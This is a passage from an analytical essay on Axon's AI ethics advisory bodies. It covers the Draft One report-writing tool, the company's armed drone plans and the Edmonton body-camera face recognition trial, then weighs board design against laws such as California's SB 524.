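EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 using police records, department policies and Axon's own manuals, and concluded that the product seemed designed to avoid audits. It is often impossible to tell which parts of a finished report the AI wrote, and no record shows whether the software or the officer produced a false statement or biased language. A defense lawyer would want to know whether the officer wrote a false statement, and so may have lied, or carelessly overlooked a software error.

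Asked about the product, Axon said that transparency and accountability were essential and that its principles guided development. But a review of an early-stage product should catch the lack of a clear record, and the old board had already asked for audit trails in license plate readers in 2019. Outsiders cannot tell whether the council missed the problem, raised it without getting Axon to fix it, or accepted the design for reasons members have not given.

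The default limits on serious cases have also proved easy for customers to relax. *This is herculean* (Baig, 2026) describes a Canadian pilot in which the Royal Canadian Mounted Police used Draft One for everything from traffic tickets to serious offenses, excluding only major crimes such as murder. The defaults can still influence cautious departments.

Axon may not have had a good way to judge the council's influence either. Its plans for 2025 included a system to track how community input shapes product design, which suggests that it had not been tracking this systematically.

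### Armed drones after 2022

Axon remained interested in armed drones after Smith paused the Taser drone in June 2022. When the former board members published their report in January 2023, Friedman pointed out that Axon was promoting armed drones that same week at its TASERCON event, according to the Policing Project. In April, Axon's leadership described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a longer-term opportunity. In July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could already produce a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to distract people. Axon (2024) told shareholders that the purchase would improve situational awareness and "power more effective means of response."

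The Markup asked Axon whether the council was advising on the drones and got no direct answer. A spokesperson said the company was still exploring the concept, had no such drones for sale, and saw the most interest in areas of public safety where they could save the lives of officers and the public.

By early 2025, Axon had stated in its Responsible Innovation Framework that "less-lethal tools integrated with remotely operated vehicles can help save lives," provided that humans make every decision to use force. The framework, which Axon says it wrote with the council, thus endorses this general idea, after the board had voted eight to four against testing it.

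Some council members may have objected to Axon's drone plans, and others may sincerely have thought, as four members of the AI Ethics Board did, that a remote Taser would save people like those they work with. The council may also have helped steer Axon away from schools, though the public reaction in 2022 could easily explain that on its own. There is no visible sign that the council slowed the drone work, and Axon has not confirmed that it asked the council about it.

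### Face recognition in Edmonton

On December 2, 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced that they were testing face recognition on body cameras. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers would wear the cameras in daylight until the end of the month. Software compared the recorded faces with two watch lists. One had 6,341 people the police had flagged under categories such as "armed and dangerous" or escape risk. The other added 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers on patrol did not learn of any matches, and trained reviewers examined them later.

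In 2019, the board had advised Axon not to develop face recognition for body-worn cameras until the technology improved. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that it had since improved. He wrote that it was "significantly more accurate," that rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that police wanted it. He said Axon chose Edmonton because its police already used face recognition and were a long-standing partner, and that what Axon learned there could inform later tests in the United States. He stressed that the test was research and "not a launch," much as he had defended the drone announcement in 2022.

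The test's design deserves some credit. A false match could not lead an officer to stop an innocent person, because the officer never saw it. Field testing is also a reasonable way to learn how often the software fails in bad light or cold weather, and the board had wanted evidence about those limits. Smith also adopted the board's approach to errors, writing that Axon would keep the chance of identifying the wrong person very low, even if that meant missing some people on the list.

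But the test did not meet several of the board's conditions. The board wanted the technology to work equally well across racial groups before it went on a body camera. Smith gave no error rates, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman said the company should publish its evaluations.

The board had also worried that a short "most wanted" list would grow. In Edmonton, about nine in ten people on the list were there because of a police flag and did not necessarily have a serious warrant. Longer lists also produce more errors. For example, if the software wrongly matched one in every million pairs of faces, checking 10,000 passersby against a list of ten people would produce an average of 0.1 false matches, while checking them against a list of 7,065 would produce about 70. Axon intends to let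 each police agency set its own list, so each agency would decide how long its list is.

Smith's evidence of benefit was also weaker than the board had asked for. He cited police leaders who called the technology a "game-changer" and a survey in which 78 percent of American adults thought it could help find missing people. The survey measures what people expect face recognition to do, not what it does on a body camera.

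The clearest gap was in public debate. Ben Henderson, chair of the Edmonton Police Commission, said the commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had not objected. But the provincial privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that McLeod said the law makes no exception for pilots, while the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not have to wait for a response. Friedman thought a pilot was a good idea in principle, but objected that police and a vendor had gone ahead without deliberation by legislators or rigorous scientific testing.

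Axon was also moving ahead of its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions. Motorola said it could put face recognition on body cameras too, but had chosen on ethical grounds not to use it for proactive identification, though it did not rule out doing so later. Police in London, however, had already been using live face recognition for years.

Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the council and the Community Impact team. He did not say what those insights were or whether the council supported the test, and the council does not appear to have published an opinion. The board's old report was more useful to critics. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, cited its conclusions against the Edmonton police more than three years after the board disbanded. Smith's essay is the latest clear sign that the council exists, and it is uncertain whether the council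 is still active in late 2026.

A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week during the test, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The software came from Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using the company's face recognition after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the Canadian test had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called the test probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada.

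As of April 2026, the police had not published results. McLeod had warned that her review might outlast the test, and she does not appear to have released any findings. Henderson said he expected a report from the police before they took any further action.

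## Whether an advisory board can restrain the company that appoints it

A company can reject an advisory board's recommendations whenever it likes, so the board restrains it only if doing so is costly. The case for such boards therefore rests on four premises:

1. The board learns about products early, while changes are still cheap. Axon usually met this condition, but it gave the board only two days' notice of the school drones.
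2. The company values the board's approval enough to give something up for it. Axon pulled back a social media tool, but it would not drop armed drones, which Friedman described to The Record as one of Smith's dreams.
3. The board can speak publicly. It published critical reports, but its members could not discuss products that Axon had not yet disclosed.
4. Members can leave, and the company suffers if they do. Axon paused the drone project as the nine resigned, but it never gave up the idea.

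The second premise matters most, because criticism and resignations only hurt a company that cares what the board's supporters think. Axon sells to police departments, and its shares rose on the day it announced the school drones. *Seeking Good Body Camera Policy*, the libertarian Cato Institute's response to the 2018 open letter, similarly argued that Axon was unlikely to accept the letter's recommendations, partly because they would let the board dramatically affect sales. It concluded that policymakers themselves would have to fix body cameras.

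Axon's record mostly supports that prediction. The company agreed to keep face matching off its cameras when it could not yet sell the feature, and it fought hardest for the product its founder most wanted. The social media tool is a partial exception, since Axon had already paid to develop it. A board like this can probably win arguments about features, defaults and products the company is unsure of, but not about the chief executive's main ambitions.

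### The board's advice to other boards

In its 2019 report, the Axon AI Ethics Board told other companies that ethics boards were an experiment, most useful where governments had not yet regulated AI. It argued that companies should govern themselves to some degree because legislatures and courts react slowly, and that even a market leader lacks the expertise to do so alone.

Board members wanted to hear about a product before design began, when they could still persuade the company to drop it or suggest changes it could afford. They recommended several rounds of questions and discussion instead of a single verdict. They had found it useful to have outside staff run their meetings, and they wanted a more diverse membership. Since no board can examine everything, they asked Axon to write checklists that its engineers could use without the board.

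Project ION had most of these advantages, but the board still collapsed when Axon announced a different use for the same kind of device. Consulting the board early and repeatedly would have helped only if a new use had required a new review.

The advice also has drawbacks. Members who spend a year designing safeguards may find it harder to oppose the product, although eight of the twelve did oppose it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it. Outside staff made the Axon board more productive but gave one organization, the Policing Project, a great deal of influence over it. A more representative membership does not bring more power, as the EEAC is more representative than the board was but works under an Axon vice president.

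### Whether the nine should have resigned

Smith told Protocol that he had announced the school drones early to "broaden the discussion with many stakeholders," including legislators, school administrators and parents. This reason had some merit, since the board itself had said in 2019 that Axon should do more to engage the public and that eleven people could not do this for the company. But Smith could have consulted both the public and the board.

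*How boards can gain from uncertainty*, from the Swiss business school IMD, took a manager's view and used Axon as an example. It described the company's task as making board members feel that their opinions count, which also helps its public image, without letting them control the business. This fairly explains why companies like advisory boards and why critics distrust them, since advisers who only feel that they have influence improve the company's reputation without benefiting the public.

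The best argument against the resignations is that members can only resign once, and by leaving they gave up their ability to question engineers, see designs before the public did, and object to the next product. Axon kept working toward armed drones, and its new council has not publicly commented on them. Smith had already paused the project when the nine published their statement. They might instead have suspended their work and agreed to return only if Axon promised them notice before future announcements.

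Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia and one of the nine members who resigned, had doubts before she left. She told Protocol that Axon had listened to the board in the past, but "maybe not so much anymore." Friedman told The Record that the board's work had depended on trust. Outsiders had often attacked its members for working with Axon at all. After the board collapsed, he said, people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to tell him that the members had been right both to do the work and to stop.

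Those correspondents were probably already sympathetic, but they were right that staying had drawbacks too. If members had stayed after Axon broke its main promise to them, they would have lent their reputations to a process that no longer worked. Other companies will also take the threat of resignation seriously only if advisers sometimes carry it out. The nine were probably right to leave, but they won only a pause and no lasting change to the rules. Jordan-McBride could only hope, as she told The Record, that the new council's members were "asking the hard questions."

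### Advice and control

Several design choices determine how far a board can act against the company's wishes. In the table below, the stronger arrangements for appointment, removal, money and votes come from Schuett and colleagues, and those for publication and notice are meant to address what went wrong at Axon.

| Choice | Axon's board | A stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Axon picked the first members, and the board ratified later ones | A separate committee picks the first members, who then choose their successors |
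| Removal | No published protection | Only for a special reason such as misconduct, by a special majority |
| Money | Axon paid members and contributed to staff costs | The company funds a trust several years in advance |
| Publication | Members could discuss only products already made public | A right to publish after a set delay, even about products the company drops |
| Notice | Consultation before a product's launch | A fixed period before any announcement, including new uses of a reviewed product |
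| Votes | Advisory | Binding by contract on specified decisions |

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council shows how much the first appointments matter. Google announced the council in 2019 with eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members, another member resigned on Twitter, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Axon chose its first members more successfully, even though many civil rights advocates declined to join its board.

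Meta went much further with its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. A special committee helped choose the first members. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Schuett and colleagues put the board's budget at $20 million a year. At the rates Axon paid in 2019, fees for twelve members would have totaled at most $180,000.

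This arrangement makes it harder for Meta to pressure the board through its funding, though Meta still appoints the trustees. The board's binding power also applies to content, where a single ruling usually costs Meta very little. A binding vote on whether to sell a new weapon could make Axon give up an entire line of business, and Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create a board that powerful.

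At the AI developer Anthropic, a body of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board of directors. Directors can replace a chief executive, which no ethics board can do, so the trust could in principle change the company's direction. But choosing directors is a slow way to influence a particular product. A similar trust at Axon might eventually have replaced Smith, but it would not necessarily have heard about the school drones any sooner.

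Making the board's votes binding would not have been enough to restrain Axon. The board had voted on a police pilot, and Axon could have argued that the vote did not cover schools. The vote might also have fallen short of the required majority. Schuett and colleagues mention 67 percent as one possible requirement, and eight votes out of twelve is 66.7 percent. Even with a clear majority, a contract cannot force a company to obey its board, and the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is having to pay damages.

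Smith objected that binding votes would have required him to appoint more members who favored the police side. If he had replaced three of the eight opponents with supporters, the board would have approved the ION pilot by seven votes to five. A company that gives a board more power has more reason to control who sits on it, so binding votes also need an independent appointment process.

A duty to give the board notice would burden the company less and would have made the most difference in 2022. The Axon board had about 48 hours, enough time to meet and object but not to study a new use of a weapon. With a month's notice, members could have given Smith their reasons for rejecting the police pilot and explained why schools were worse. He might still have gone ahead. A company facing a real emergency might need an exception, but Axon's drones were years from being ready, so it would have lost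 very little by waiting.

A right to publish is harder to arrange, because engineers may be less open with advisers who can write about unfinished products. Delaying publication by a year or two would reduce that problem and still let outsiders see which products a board had stopped.

### What laws can do that boards cannot

Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who also resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop," because ethics is subjective and nonbinding and easily gives way to commercial interests. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked with the board, called it "very problematic" that the public relies on companies to set up such boards at all. He added that vendors often sell police technology without independent evidence that it makes people safer.

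The board agreed with them that law was needed. In 2019 it said that companies should not be left to regulate themselves and that governments and courts should be more active, as Xconomy reported. Isaacs's objection is stronger when a board makes legislation seem unnecessary, but Axon's board repeatedly asked for legislation, and its reports gave lawmakers and advocates something to cite.

A law also applies to every vendor. If Axon's advisers had persuaded the company to withdraw Draft One, departments could have bought from Motorola Solutions, which also sells an AI tool for drafting police reports, according to the ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026).

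AI-written reports are a good test of Calo's view, because two states have passed laws on them. Utah's SB 180, from 2025, requires a report written with generative AI to carry a disclaimer and the officer to certify that they checked its accuracy. California's much stricter SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires the report to name the AI program and the officer to sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software drew on.

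California's law directly addresses the problem EFF found in Draft One, that nobody could tell which words came from the software. A defense lawyer in California should be able to compare the AI draft with the final report, while one in Utah would learn that the officer had used AI but not necessarily which sentences it wrote. California's law applies to police departments, but it also affects vendors, because departments need software that lets them keep the drafts. The EEAC advised on Draft One, but there is no public sign that it secured this feature.

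The Policing Project's *Featured Resources* include a model statute that would extend the idea to all police AI. It would require departments to disclose AI use in their reports, keep an inventory of their tools and publish a policy for each use. Its effect depends on legislatures adopting it.

Laws have done less about face recognition. California banned it on police body cameras from January 2020, but the ban expired after three years. Congress had passed no general law on police use of the technology by the end of 2025. Axon's voluntary commitment lasted longer, since the company did not test face matching on officers' cameras in Edmonton until December 2025. Technical limits may explain some of that restraint, but Calo's legal backstop was missing for much of the time that Axon kept its commitment.

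Public pressure can fill part of this gap. EFF (2022), whose lawyer Jennifer Lynch had sat on the board, argued that police are often unaccountable and have many ways to pay for invasive technology, so campaigners should also press the companies that sell it. EFF had urged people to question Smith during his Reddit session about the school drones. Public pressure can work quickly, but only if the company announces its plans and enough people are angry about them.

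Some people who worked on the board have since proposed more permanent outside checks. In *Policing Police Tech*, Friedman, Heydari and colleagues (2022) considered an independent body, public or non-profit, that would certify police technology before departments used it. The body would test whether a product worked and assess its effects on privacy, racial justice and civil rights. They thought the idea deserved serious consideration but worried that certification might undercut binding laws and that the body would struggle to win cooperation from vendors and the public.

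Miles Brundage, another of the nine, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of advanced AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules," a remark that drew on his time at OpenAI, not Axon. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses AVERI's case for auditing whole organizations instead of single AI models. Such an audit of Axon could have checked whether the company was keeping its promises to its advisers, which a review of one product would miss.

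Neither certification nor an audit would have stopped Smith from announcing the school drones, because there was no product yet to examine. But a certification requirement could have kept the drones out of schools until someone outside Axon had tested whether they worked.
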